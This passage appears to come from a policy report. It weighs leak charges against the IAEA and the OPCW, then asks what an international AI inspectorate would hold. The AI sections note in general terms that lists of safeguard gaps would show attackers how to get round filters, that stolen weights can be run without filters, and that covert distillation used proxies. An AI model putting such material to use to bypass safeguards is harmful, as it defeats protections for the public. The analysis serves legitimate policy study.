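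The 2012 theft of data from the IAEA is better established because the agency confirmed it. That November, a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The agency said the information had been stolen from an old server that it had shut down some time before. Amano said he did not believe the thieves had obtained confidential safeguards information. The group claimed to have more sensitive material, but it had an obvious interest in exaggerating.

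Nobody has publicly established who was behind Parastoo. It wanted the experts to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. That goal and its name suggest sympathy for Iran, but they do not show that it worked for the Iranian government. Somebody else could have chosen both in order to cast suspicion on Iran.

Even the contact list could have caused harm, because it identified people who advised the agency. An intelligence service could have used it to decide whom to approach, deceive or threaten. The stolen data also came from a machine the agency no longer used. An inspectorate has to protect old data for as long as it could hurt someone, possibly for decades after the inspection.

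The strongest evidence of an outside operation involves the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians with diplomatic passports near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their hired car contained equipment for breaking into computer networks. The Netherlands expelled them the same day and in October named them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

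The Dutch government published photographs of the car and its contents, along with the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi ride from a GRU building to a Moscow airport. The US Justice Department charged the four men, among others, on the day of the Dutch announcement. No court has tried them. Russia said they had been on a routine trip, but the physical evidence makes that very hard to believe. The Dutch said they had stopped the operation before the men got into the OPCW's network.

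The timing suggests that the men targeted the OPCW because of its work on two cases that involved Russian interests. One day before the Dutch intervened, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's findings about the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. It was also preparing to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, where Russia was supporting the government. The Dutch said the men planned to travel on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW.

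As an OPCW member, Russia would have received the official reports anyway. The GRU presumably wanted information the reports left out, such as the laboratories' working data, witnesses' names or advance knowledge of the inspectors' conclusions. If an inspectorate shares less with its member states, some of them may therefore have more reason to steal what it withholds.

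## Iran's charges against the IAEA and the evidence for them

Since at least 2010, Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its enemies. Its officials have made four charges: that the agency exposed scientists who were later assassinated, that information about nuclear sites reached saboteurs and bombers, that some inspectors were spies, and that Director General Rafael Grossi coordinated with Israel.

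The public record contains no proof of any of Iran's charges against the IAEA. But Iran has reason to worry, because assassins have killed its scientists, Israel and the United States have bombed its nuclear facilities, and American spies worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq.

### How to test a charge of leaking

Four questions help with each charge:

- What exactly did the agency allegedly pass on? Anyone can compare a particular letter with what an attacker later did, but nobody can check a claim that "information" leaked.
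- Did only the agency hold it? Strictly, the answer is almost always no, because Iran supplied or witnessed most of what the inspectors collected. A secret that appeared nowhere else could still have come from Vienna or from inside Iran.
- Is there a document or a witness, and can anyone outside the Iranian government check it?
- What else could explain the killing, explosion or air strike?

The lack of proof is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because an official in Vienna who privately gave a name to a foreign diplomat would leave no record for Iran to find.

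Iran does have part of the evidence, however. It knows what it told the agency and when, so it could name a letter and point to an attack that depended on it. It could also give the agency a false detail, tell nobody else, and see whether Israel acted on it. Iran may not want to confirm what a sensitive letter contained, but it has less reason for secrecy once bombs have destroyed the building the letter described. Its failure to name a leaked item therefore counts against a charge more than the lack of a confession from the IAEA or Israel does.

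### Did the agency expose scientists?

In November 2010, bombers in Tehran killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari and wounded another, Fereydoon Abbasi. A year later, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to its director general, Yukiya Amano, that releasing scientists' names had "made them targets for assassination". According to Good Morning America, he also said that disclosing names broke the agency's rules.

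The IAEA's report that month on Iran's suspected weapons research did name Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as a leader of the work. Attackers ambushed and killed him near Tehran in 2020. But his name was already public when the report came out, because the Security Council had put him on its sanctions list in March 2007. Resolution 1747, which added him, noted that the IAEA wanted to interview him and that Iran had refused. The same list included Abbasi.

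Iran made a more serious charge after Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan was killed on 11 January 2012. *Adversaries of Iran Said to Be Stepping Up Covert Actions* (Shane, 2012) reports that he was 32 and in charge of procurement at the Natanz enrichment plant, and that a magnetic bomb on his car killed him. Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. Israel Hayom's *Iran hints at UN involvement in scientist's killing* quoted him as saying this indicated that UN agencies "may have played a role" in leaking information.

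This charge at least concerns a particular man and meeting. But senior staff at Natanz had to deal with inspectors, so he would probably have met them recently even if the agency had leaked nothing. Foreign intelligence services also had reason to watch anyone who bought equipment for an enrichment plant. According to RFE/RL, Al Habib himself spoke of a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the Security Council's sanctions list as well as the agency's interviews.

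Iran also blamed other governments at the time. Its foreign ministry spokesman held those who had disclosed scientists' names responsible, and said people believed the United States and Britain were behind the attacks (ISNA, *Iran blames countries disclose names of scientists*, 2012).

In June 2025, an unnamed source in Iranian intelligence made a stronger version of the charge. The source told the Fars news agency that the IAEA had secretly given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The report appeared on 10 June, three days before Israel attacked Iran, so the source must have meant killings before that attack.

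Many more scientists died in the war that followed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* says that the Israeli military named 11 it had killed and that press reports brought the total to almost 20. In July, Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, told a Lebanese television channel that Grossi had shared scientists' names with Israel (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). Neither Rasouli nor the source at Fars is reported to have identified a victim whom Israel could have known about only through the agency.

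Israel had other ways to learn who these people were. Abbasi and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, who both died in the June attacks, were public figures. Abbasi had run Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and sat in parliament, and Tehranchi was president of a large university. Israel also had the nuclear archive, over 100,000 documents that its agents took from a storage site in Tehran in January 2018. The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* describes a handwritten note in the archive from a senior official to Fakhrizadeh. An archive like this is a better guide to who worked on weapons than a list of people who met inspectors at declared plants.

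An assassin also has to know where the victim will be. Haaretz (2025) reported that an Israeli strike killed Seyed Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, who was already under public sanctions, in the northern province of Gilan shortly before the ceasefire. The strike destroyed four homes. Inspectors have no obvious reason to collect home addresses, and they could hardly have known where he would be that day. Informants, phone tracking or surveillance explain such a strike much better.

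The agency is a more plausible source of information about people whom no government had listed and who dealt with inspectors as part of their job. Ahmadi Roshan's case is therefore the strongest of these, although the only evidence of a leak is his meeting with inspectors.

### Did the agency's information help attacks on nuclear sites?

Abbasi made this charge himself in September 2012, when he was head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. He told the IAEA's General Conference that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow the month before, and that early the next morning the agency had asked for an unannounced inspection. He suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency and wanted to check the damage.

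The timing of the visit, the morning after the explosion, was odd enough to justify a question. But the agency regularly asked for short-notice visits to Fordow, and anyone could follow power lines without an inspector's help. If the agency had played a role in the explosion, sending someone to the plant so soon would also have drawn attention to it.

Iran's suspicion about cameras was easier to investigate. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, along with some of the agency's cameras. Iranian officials suggested that the attackers had used the cameras, and Grossi called the idea absurd. It was reasonable to check, since American technicians had allegedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera system. That December the agency agreed to give Iran's security officials a sample camera to examine, and Iran agreed to let the agency install replacements. Examining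 a sample could not rule out earlier tampering with the old cameras, but it addressed Iran's suspicion much better than a denial did.

Mohammad Eslami, who now heads the Atomic Energy Organization, made the most testable charge about the 2025 air strikes. According to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025), he said in November 2025 that only the IAEA had the location of one bombed site, a plant for making reactor fuel plates. If that were true, the agency would be a leading suspect in leaking it.

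Eslami's claim cannot be literally true, because Iranian builders, guards and staff also knew where the plant was. If he meant the fuel plate plant at Isfahan, the agency's reports had placed it there for more than a decade, and the press had published many of those reports. Perhaps he meant that only the agency knew which building it was in. Iran could support this by publishing the date it told the agency and any steps it took to hide the building's purpose from others. Even then, it would have to rule out a leak by an Iranian insider.

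The attackers' main targets had been public knowledge for years. Eslami's letters to Grossi that June, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), list strikes on Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and the heavy water reactor at Khandab.

The letters accuse Grossi of inaction and of being an accomplice to the attacks. They do not allege that he leaked the locations, although Fars had reported a leak to Israel days earlier. Eslami came closest to such a charge when he objected to Grossi's remark that only a "very, very destructive force" could affect an Iranian site. An attacker might care how well protected a site is, but Grossi made the remark in public, and Israel and the United States had studied Iran's underground plants for years.

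Iran raised the subject again on 8 September 2026. According to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from Iran's official news agency, IRNA, the government said that breaches at the IAEA had exposed sensitive information that was later used to help sabotage inspected sites. IRNA's summary did not identify the information, the breach or the act of sabotage.

Iranian officials have also acknowledged leaks from inside Iran. In July 2026 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi admitted that the intelligence breach that had enabled Israel to strike Iran's top leaders "likely still exists", according to Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026). He was talking about the strikes on leaders, not those on nuclear plants, but a service that could find generals and ministers through sources inside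 Iran could probably find a factory the same way.

### Were inspectors spying?

In June 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, accusing them of writing a false report and disclosing information too early. The IAEA replied that it had full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. That December Iran's intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said the agency had sent spies among its inspectors. In his July 2025 interview, Rasouli accused inspectors of spying on nuclear facilities.

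An inspector's job is to examine nuclear facilities, so "spying" has to mean something more, such as carrying a hidden device or reporting to a government. Rasouli reportedly did not name an inspector or present a captured device, which together would be strong evidence.

The lack of proof is weaker evidence against the charge that inspectors tell intelligence services what they saw than against Iran's other charges, because an inspector who described a centrifuge hall to an intelligence officer back home would leave no trace in Iran. Many UNSCOM inspectors probably briefed their governments, though the IAEA relies less on staff lent by governments.

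Iran's safeguards agreement let it reject inspectors without proving anything against them. Iran used this power against experienced inspectors from Europe and explained why in a June 2025 note, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The note calls the removals a response to the "political action" of Britain, France and Germany on the agency's Board, and adds that Iran could not be expected to place full confidence in inspectors from those countries. It does not accuse any of the inspectors of spying.

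The agency complained that losing experienced people made its work less effective. Iran answered that 125 inspectors still worked in the agency's office for Iran. A staff of that size could still be less effective, because a new inspector may not notice that a pipe has moved since the last visit.

### Did Grossi work with Israel?

On the weekend of 7 June 2025, Iranian state television said that Iran had seized a large collection of secret Israeli nuclear documents. Grossi told reporters the following Monday that the material seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects. According to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*, he said the agency had received no official communication about it.

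The next day Fars's intelligence source said the documents proved that the agency had been passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel through secret channels. Iran could have supported this claim by publishing one of its own letters with Israeli markings on it.

The first papers Iran released were much less impressive. They were mainly emails in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA, helped plan a discussion panel for an American university in 2020. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* noted that the papers did not appear to deal directly with Grossi.

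A second batch came out on 12 June, and Iranian outlets said it showed Grossi siding with Israel since 2016. It included a request, dated 10 May 2016, for an "immediate meeting" between him and Zafary-Odiz (Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025)). But Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador to the agency and did not take it over until late 2019, so the request was for a meeting between two ambassadors.

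The Jerusalem Post described the rest as public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, letters and emails arranging routine consultations, and Zafary-Odiz's personal emails. It found nothing to show that Grossi had judged the evidence unfairly. Ynet and the Jerusalem Post are Israeli and may have wanted to play the documents down. But Iran chose what to publish, and neither outlet described any confidential Iranian letter among the papers. Iran may be withholding better evidence to protect its source, but the published papers show only that Grossi had contact with an Israeli diplomat, which was part of his work.

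Iran released more material in September 2025, but it reportedly concerned Israel's nuclear programme rather than leaks from the IAEA. Intelligence Minister Esmail Khatib said that Iran had identified 189 Israeli scientists and senior officials, and the broadcast showed names and identity cards, according to Iran International. In 2011 Iran had condemned the IAEA for similarly exposing Iranian scientists. Khatib also alleged that Israelis had supplied the material for money or out of hatred for their prime minister (Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*). If so, Iran got Israel's nuclear secrets from insiders, and Israel could plausibly have got Iran's the same way.

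Iran's related complaint, that the agency relied on Israeli intelligence, has better support. Iran raised it in its June 2025 note, where it accused Israel of sabotage and of killing Iranian scientists. Israel did give the agency material from the stolen archive, and according to the Jerusalem Post, Grossi has said that the agency carried out its own review and checks. Iran may reasonably distrust the source, but the agency did not leak anything by receiving this material.

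These contacts create an opportunity for leakage, as UNSCOM's did, because asking about a document from the archive may reveal where inspectors plan to go next. Nobody has published evidence that Grossi or his staff went beyond such questions, and outsiders could not easily find out if they had.

Eslami repeated the charge on 5 November 2026. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become part of the enemy and was passing information to it, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*. The article did not identify any specific information that Grossi had allegedly passed. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not immediately respond.

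Eslami was responding to an American threat to attack Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. The site is a poor example of a leak from inspections, because Grossi had complained in 2025 that Iran would not tell the agency what it was for. Eslami also had a recent grievance: Austria had kept him out of a meeting at the agency in September (ABC News' *Iran denounces Austria for blocking its nuclear chief from a meeting* (2026)).

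Ten days later Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained more narrowly that IAEA reports kept reaching Western media before their official release. He called this a "structural and intentional flaw" and blamed American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Reports do leak, but many governments receive them, so a leak does not show that the agency's management intended it.

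### Iran's copies of confidential agency documents

The agency has made a charge of its own against Iran. In its report of 31 May 2025, it told member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Reuters saw the report, and NDTV published the Reuters story as *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Grossi said the matter dated back a few years. When a reporter asked whether the documents were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency, he said no.

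*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) states that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. An inspected state could use them to prepare answers or clear out a building. The IAEA's report did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents. Iran called the accusation slander and demanded that the agency withdraw it.

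The four questions apply to this charge too. The agency says Iran obtained its confidential papers, which is more specific than saying Iran obtained "information". But it has not published its evidence, so outsiders have to rely on its word.

More detailed evidence concerns an earlier period. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote comments on them and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records. The Times of Israel described one case in which Iran's intelligence service sent officials an IAEA document listing 18 questions the agency intended to ask. The service also gave them three days' warning of an inspection near Arak.

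The papers came from the archive that Israel had taken, and the Journal said it received them from the intelligence agency of a Middle Eastern country opposed to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel had a motive to forge the papers or release them selectively. But a former IAEA official told the Journal that the IAEA documents were authentic, which makes a complete forgery less likely. The IAEA may have given Iran some of these documents itself, since inspectors sometimes send questions ahead of a visit. However, the Iranian officials credited "intelligence methods" for getting the reports, which suggests that the IAEA did not send them.

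It is unclear whether the agency's 2025 finding concerned these papers or a later operation. The two accounts may therefore describe the same case, with Israel as a source for both.

If the finding is right, it partly supports Iran's charges, because the agency could not keep its most sensitive papers from a determined intelligence service. If Iranian agents could get them, Israeli or American agents probably could too. That would be leakage by theft, however, and would not mean that Grossi had betrayed Iran.

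The finding also makes it harder to rely on anything Iran publishes. If Iran produced a genuine confidential IAEA document and said its agents had found it in Israeli files, the document would not prove that Israel had ever had it, because Iran might have taken it from the agency directly. Iran would need to show something that only an Israeli office could have added, such as notes or a filing record, and let independent experts examine it. Most of the emails published in June 2025 do not raise this problem, because they seem to have come from Zafary-Odiz's correspondence, but they also contain the least information about the agency.

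### How Iran stopped most inspections

On 12 June 2025, the day the second batch of papers came out, the agency's Board voted 19 to 3 to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Three days later, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Under the law, inspectors could return only once the Supreme National Security Council judged that Iran's nuclear sites and scientists were safe.

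President Masoud Pezeshkian ratified the law at the start of July, and the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran. On 5 July Rasouli said that Iran would no longer let Grossi in because he had "betrayed his mandate" by sharing scientists' names. Iran had presented the law, by contrast, as a response to the attacks.

The break was not complete. Araghchi signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo that September on resuming inspections, but Iran declared it void in November after another Board vote criticizing Iran. By February 2026, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado, inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the June attacks, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

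Access worsened after the United States and Israel began a new offensive on 28 February 2026. Between then and early June, the agency inspected only the Bushehr power plant. The Associated Press reported in *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) that the agency could no longer give the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they had been unable to verify Iran's for almost a year.

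In the autumn, Iran's stated reason for refusing inspections was the danger of further attacks, though it had also written to the agency about confidentiality. In September it called normal inspections under continuous aggression "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency told its members on 13 November that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

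### Attacks or leaks?

The attacks explain the loss of access much better than the leak charges do. Iran had complained of leaks and spying for about 15 years while continuing to admit inspectors, and the IAEA counted 493 inspections there in 2024. Iran passed the suspension law within two weeks of the first bombs. When it later let some inspectors back, it sent them to undamaged sites. A government that mainly feared spies would have had reason to keep them out of those sites too.

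But the two causes overlap at the bombed sites. A military planner wants to know whether a tunnel collapsed, whether the centrifuges survived and where the uranium is now. An inspector would have to answer some of the same questions to do the job, and the answers would reach Washington through the agency's ordinary reports. Iran could reasonably fear that the first inspection of a bombed site would help the United States or Israel plan a second attack, even if everyone at the agency obeyed the rules.

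That does not release Iran from its safeguards agreement, and Iran had other reasons to keep inspectors away. Its highly enriched uranium is harder to bomb when its location is uncertain, and that uncertainty may give Iran something to bargain with.

Some critics think the charges against the agency are a pretext. The Jerusalem Post argued in June 2025 that Iran was trying to discredit Grossi because it faced condemnation by the Board and possibly the return of UN sanctions. The timing supports this. Iran announced its cache of documents a week after Grossi's critical report and published them on the day of the Board's vote. The report also gave Iran good reason to prefer an argument about Grossi's loyalty. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called it clear evidence that Iran had violated its obligations, though it noted that the agency had found no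 sign of a current secret programme.

Araghchi's agreement with Grossi in Cairo also fits this view, since it came about two months after Rasouli accused Grossi of giving scientists' names to Israel. But governments often have to negotiate with people they distrust, and different parts of the Iranian government may have disagreed about Grossi.

Iran's fear of leaks is probably also sincere, even if its officials choose the most useful time to make their accusations. They were already complaining in 2010, long before Grossi led the agency. They had seen colleagues die, and they knew what had happened to Iraq under UNSCOM.

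Iran's main excuse for keeping inspectors out is the bombing, and nobody disputes that it happened. The leak charges have been more useful for attacking Grossi's credibility and, through it, the findings his inspectors made before they lost access.

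## What an international AI inspectorate would hold and what a leak would cost

The IAEA's reports on Iran gave quantities and locations, which a hostile government still had to find a way to use. An international AI inspectorate could hold material that a thief could use immediately, especially the weights of the models it inspected. How much it held would depend on the rules it had to verify compliance with.

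*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several rules that an agreement might include. States might have to test their most advanced models for risks to international security, put safety measures in place before wide release, or stop work on a model with unmanageable risks. They might also have to disclose how much computing went into a model, share access to their best models, or limit models built for military use. Baker and colleagues argue that checking these very different rules would involve much the same work of finding out which models, data and code a developer really used, then running tests on them.

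Even a modest rule could lead inspectors to very sensitive material. Suppose a treaty only requires developers to test each model before release. The result might fit on one page, but a dishonest developer could test a harmless model and release a different one. To rule that out, someone would have to confirm that the released weights were the ones tested.

A cap on the size of training runs would have a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check one. They would visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure no chips left. The operator would keep a register of what the chips had done, and inspectors would repeat some of the listed jobs to check its accuracy. The operator would then show that too little computing time remained for a forbidden run.

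For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million of them, the other 300,000 are too few to hide a training run that needs 5 million. But somebody needs a job's code, data and often its starting weights to repeat it exactly.

Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. This would exempt most companies, but not the ones with the most valuable secrets.

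The lifetimes in the table are rough estimates, since they depend on how quickly rivals catch up.

| Information | Rule it would help verify | Who would want it | Can the owner undo a leak? | How long it keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Testing before release; halting a dangerous model; sharing a particular model | Rival developers, armed forces, intelligence services, criminals | No | A year or two for a competitor; much longer for someone who wants one dangerous ability |
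| Training code and methods | Safety measures during development; limits on training | Rival developers and the governments behind them | No | Until rivals find something as good, perhaps months or a few years |
| Training data and users' conversations | Limits on military or dangerous data; safety measures in use | Rival developers; intelligence services looking for personal or business secrets | No | Years; personal information can matter for a lifetime |
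| Records of computing use | Caps on training; checks for undeclared training | Rivals and governments trying to predict the next model | No, but the records soon go out of date | Months |
| Test results | Risk tests; disclosure rules | Governments, rivals, attackers | Sometimes, if the developer can fix the fault | From days to years |
| Safeguards and their weak points | Safety measures in use | Criminals, intelligence services | Partly, by repairing the safeguards | Until the repair; indefinitely against a stolen copy of the model |
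| Data centre layout and security | Chip counts; checks that chips stay in place | Thieves, saboteurs, military planners | Partly, by changing the security | Until the change; for the layout, as long as the building stands |

Inspectors would also learn names. Baker and colleagues propose interviewing staff and setting up whistleblower programmes, as do Scher and Thiergart. An AI inspectorate could therefore know who had designed a model and who had complained about it. A list of these people would be as sensitive as UNSCOM's list of Iraqi biologists.

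### Stockpile figures and copied weights

A government that read the IAEA's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium learned how close Iran was to a bomb but got no closer to building one itself. Similarly, a rival that sees an AI model's test results may learn that the model writes excellent software without getting any better at writing software itself. But someone who copies the model's weights gets that ability without paying for the computing time, salaries and failed experiments that went into it.

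The owner may not notice the theft, either, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The IAEA's seals and measurements depend on the fact that stealing uranium leaves less of it behind.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to stolen model weights is a stolen centrifuge design. A country with the design would still have to obtain special materials, build thousands of machines and find uranium, while someone with the weights mainly needs chips. The largest models need many chips, which would hamper a criminal gang or a poor country far more than the United States or China.

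For a strong rival, the training methods might be more valuable than the weights. Stolen weights would save it the time needed to build an equally good model, perhaps months, but a better training method could improve every model it built afterwards. An inspector could also remember a good idea, whereas stealing weights means moving a very large file.

Nuclear secrets tend to stay useful longer than AI secrets. Iraq's calutrons used a method, developed by American scientists during the Second World War, that could still have produced bomb material in 1991. A leading AI model may be ordinary within a year or two.

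But a model that can help somebody make a nerve agent can do so just as well after its developer has replaced it with a better one, so a terrorist would remain interested in it long after commercial rivals had stopped caring. An inspectorate would therefore have to protect or reliably delete weights that their owner no longer sold. The 2012 theft from the IAEA similarly involved a server that the agency had already shut down.

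### Leaks that a company could repair

A company can recover from a leak if it can change what the leaked information describes, for example by rewriting a filter or replacing a door lock. It cannot make leaked customer conversations private again.

Users' conversations with chatbots might matter to inspectors because Baker and colleagues include prompts and the model's answers among the data that a rule could cover. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their unfinished work. A foreign intelligence service could use the records to find out what an engineer at a defence company was building, without stealing any AI technology.

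Safeguards are easier to repair. Many of them are filters that block dangerous requests, or automatic checks on the model's answers. An inspector would want a list of what they miss, but the same list would show an attacker how to get past them. The company could close the gaps once it knew about the leak, but it might not find out for a long time. The antennas that American technicians allegedly hid in UNSCOM's camera system had reportedly been in use for three years when a newspaper exposed them. Repairs also would not affect a stolen copy of the model, which the thief could run without the filters.

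A data centre is too big to hide, but its layout is still sensitive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one way to monitor a model's use is to keep its weights inside a data centre with strong security and watch the centre closely. The inspectors would then know how doors, cameras and network connections protected the weights, and a thief with that description would be much closer to stealing them. A military planner could use the floor plan to find the electrical transformers or the cooling plant.

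### Rivals who would also supply the inspectors

A company could sell access to a stolen AI model while its government used the same model to look for weaknesses in enemy networks, whereas a report on another country's uranium would be of little use to a company. An article in Just Security, an American publication on national security law, warns that abilities extracted from American models could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, a Chinese strategy for sharing technology between civilian companies and the military.

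China could reasonably have the same worry about the United States. American agencies kept intelligence they had gathered through UNSCOM, and Chinese officials could ask what would stop those agencies from doing the same in a Chinese data centre.

Most leading AI developers are in these two countries, so the two have the most to lose from a leak, but they are also well placed to cause one. Many of the engineers an inspectorate would want to hire work there, their companies could supply much of its equipment, and their intelligence services are among the most capable in the world. UNSCOM had a milder version of this problem. Ekéus could turn to only five countries for long-range missile experts, but UNSCOM was not inspecting any of them, whereas an AI inspectorate would need experts from the states it was inspecting.

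Intelligence services would probably be involved in verifying an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify one, including having national agencies gather information from human sources, computers and intercepted communications. This is realistic, given how much UNSCOM and the IAEA gained from tips. But the agencies that helped to catch a violator would have their own reasons for wanting the violator's model weights.

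Stealing AI secrets need not take an elaborate operation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google software engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. An inspector might see the secrets of several companies, while an employee usually sees those of one.

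### The cryptography findings of 2026

Some test results could do harm by themselves. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published that July, describes two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

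Later findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

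The statement did not mention a pause in research, but two days earlier the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, added that Google had paused too. Its two unnamed sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people who did such research, and a requirement that the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules.

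The companies have confirmed the discoveries and the restricted access, but the reports of the pauses and the proposed first look come from anonymous sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say publicly that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The NSA protects American communications and also breaks foreign codes, so it could use an early look for either purpose. Its public actions fit protection. On 2 December it urged operators of national security systems to switch quickly to newer encryption without those weaknesses. But an agency that learned of a weakness months before other governments could also have exploited it in the meantime, though no evidence has emerged that the NSA did so.

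VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported a fear among American intelligence officials that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Such a theft could expose old messages as well as new ones. An NSA notice quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

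Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, but the change cannot protect data that somebody has already recorded. An inspectorate would face the same problem, because a rival could store the inspectorate's encrypted files and wait for a way to read them.

VandeHei also reported, without naming sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If the report is right, an American intelligence service already sees some of what an international inspectorate would ask for. Other governments might then doubt that American companies could show inspectors a finding the NSA wanted to keep secret.

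### The dispute over distillation

A rival can obtain part of a model's ability without having its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of covertly extracting billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from American models. They alleged that the companies had made millions of requests since at least late 2024, using proxies to get around geographic restrictions and sharing subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. The agencies thought the extraction had greatly shortened the companies' development work. They said it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness"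 but did not allege that Beijing had ordered it.

China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself but object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

The American government has treated covert distillation as more than a breach of contract. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" when it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

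It is unclear how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of these companies' development strategy. But Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last. If the accusations are right, the companies went to great trouble just to collect a model's answers, so they would presumably value its weights even more. But if distillation works well, a rival has less need to steal the weights.

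The dispute also matters for ordinary test records, because an inspector who files a model's answers to thousands of difficult questions has created material that could help train a rival model. A normal set of tests would produce far less text than the billions of tokens in the American accusation, so a leak would usually transfer only a small part of the model's ability. The records would be more useful to a rival if the tests covered a rare skill, such as finding software flaws, or recorded the model's reasoning as well as its answers. An inspectorate with unlimited, unmonitored use of a model could leak much more of the model's ability, even if the weights never left the developer's building.

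## Checking AI models without taking their secrets away

Inspectors cannot leak a model's weights if they never hold them, so researchers have designed checks in which the weights, code and training data stay on the developer's premises and inspectors receive only a short answer, such as pass or fail. This can work because inspectors usually need much less information than the secret contains. For example, they may only need to know whether the developer trained the model as declared, which is a yes-or-no question however large the model is.

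### One check from start to finish

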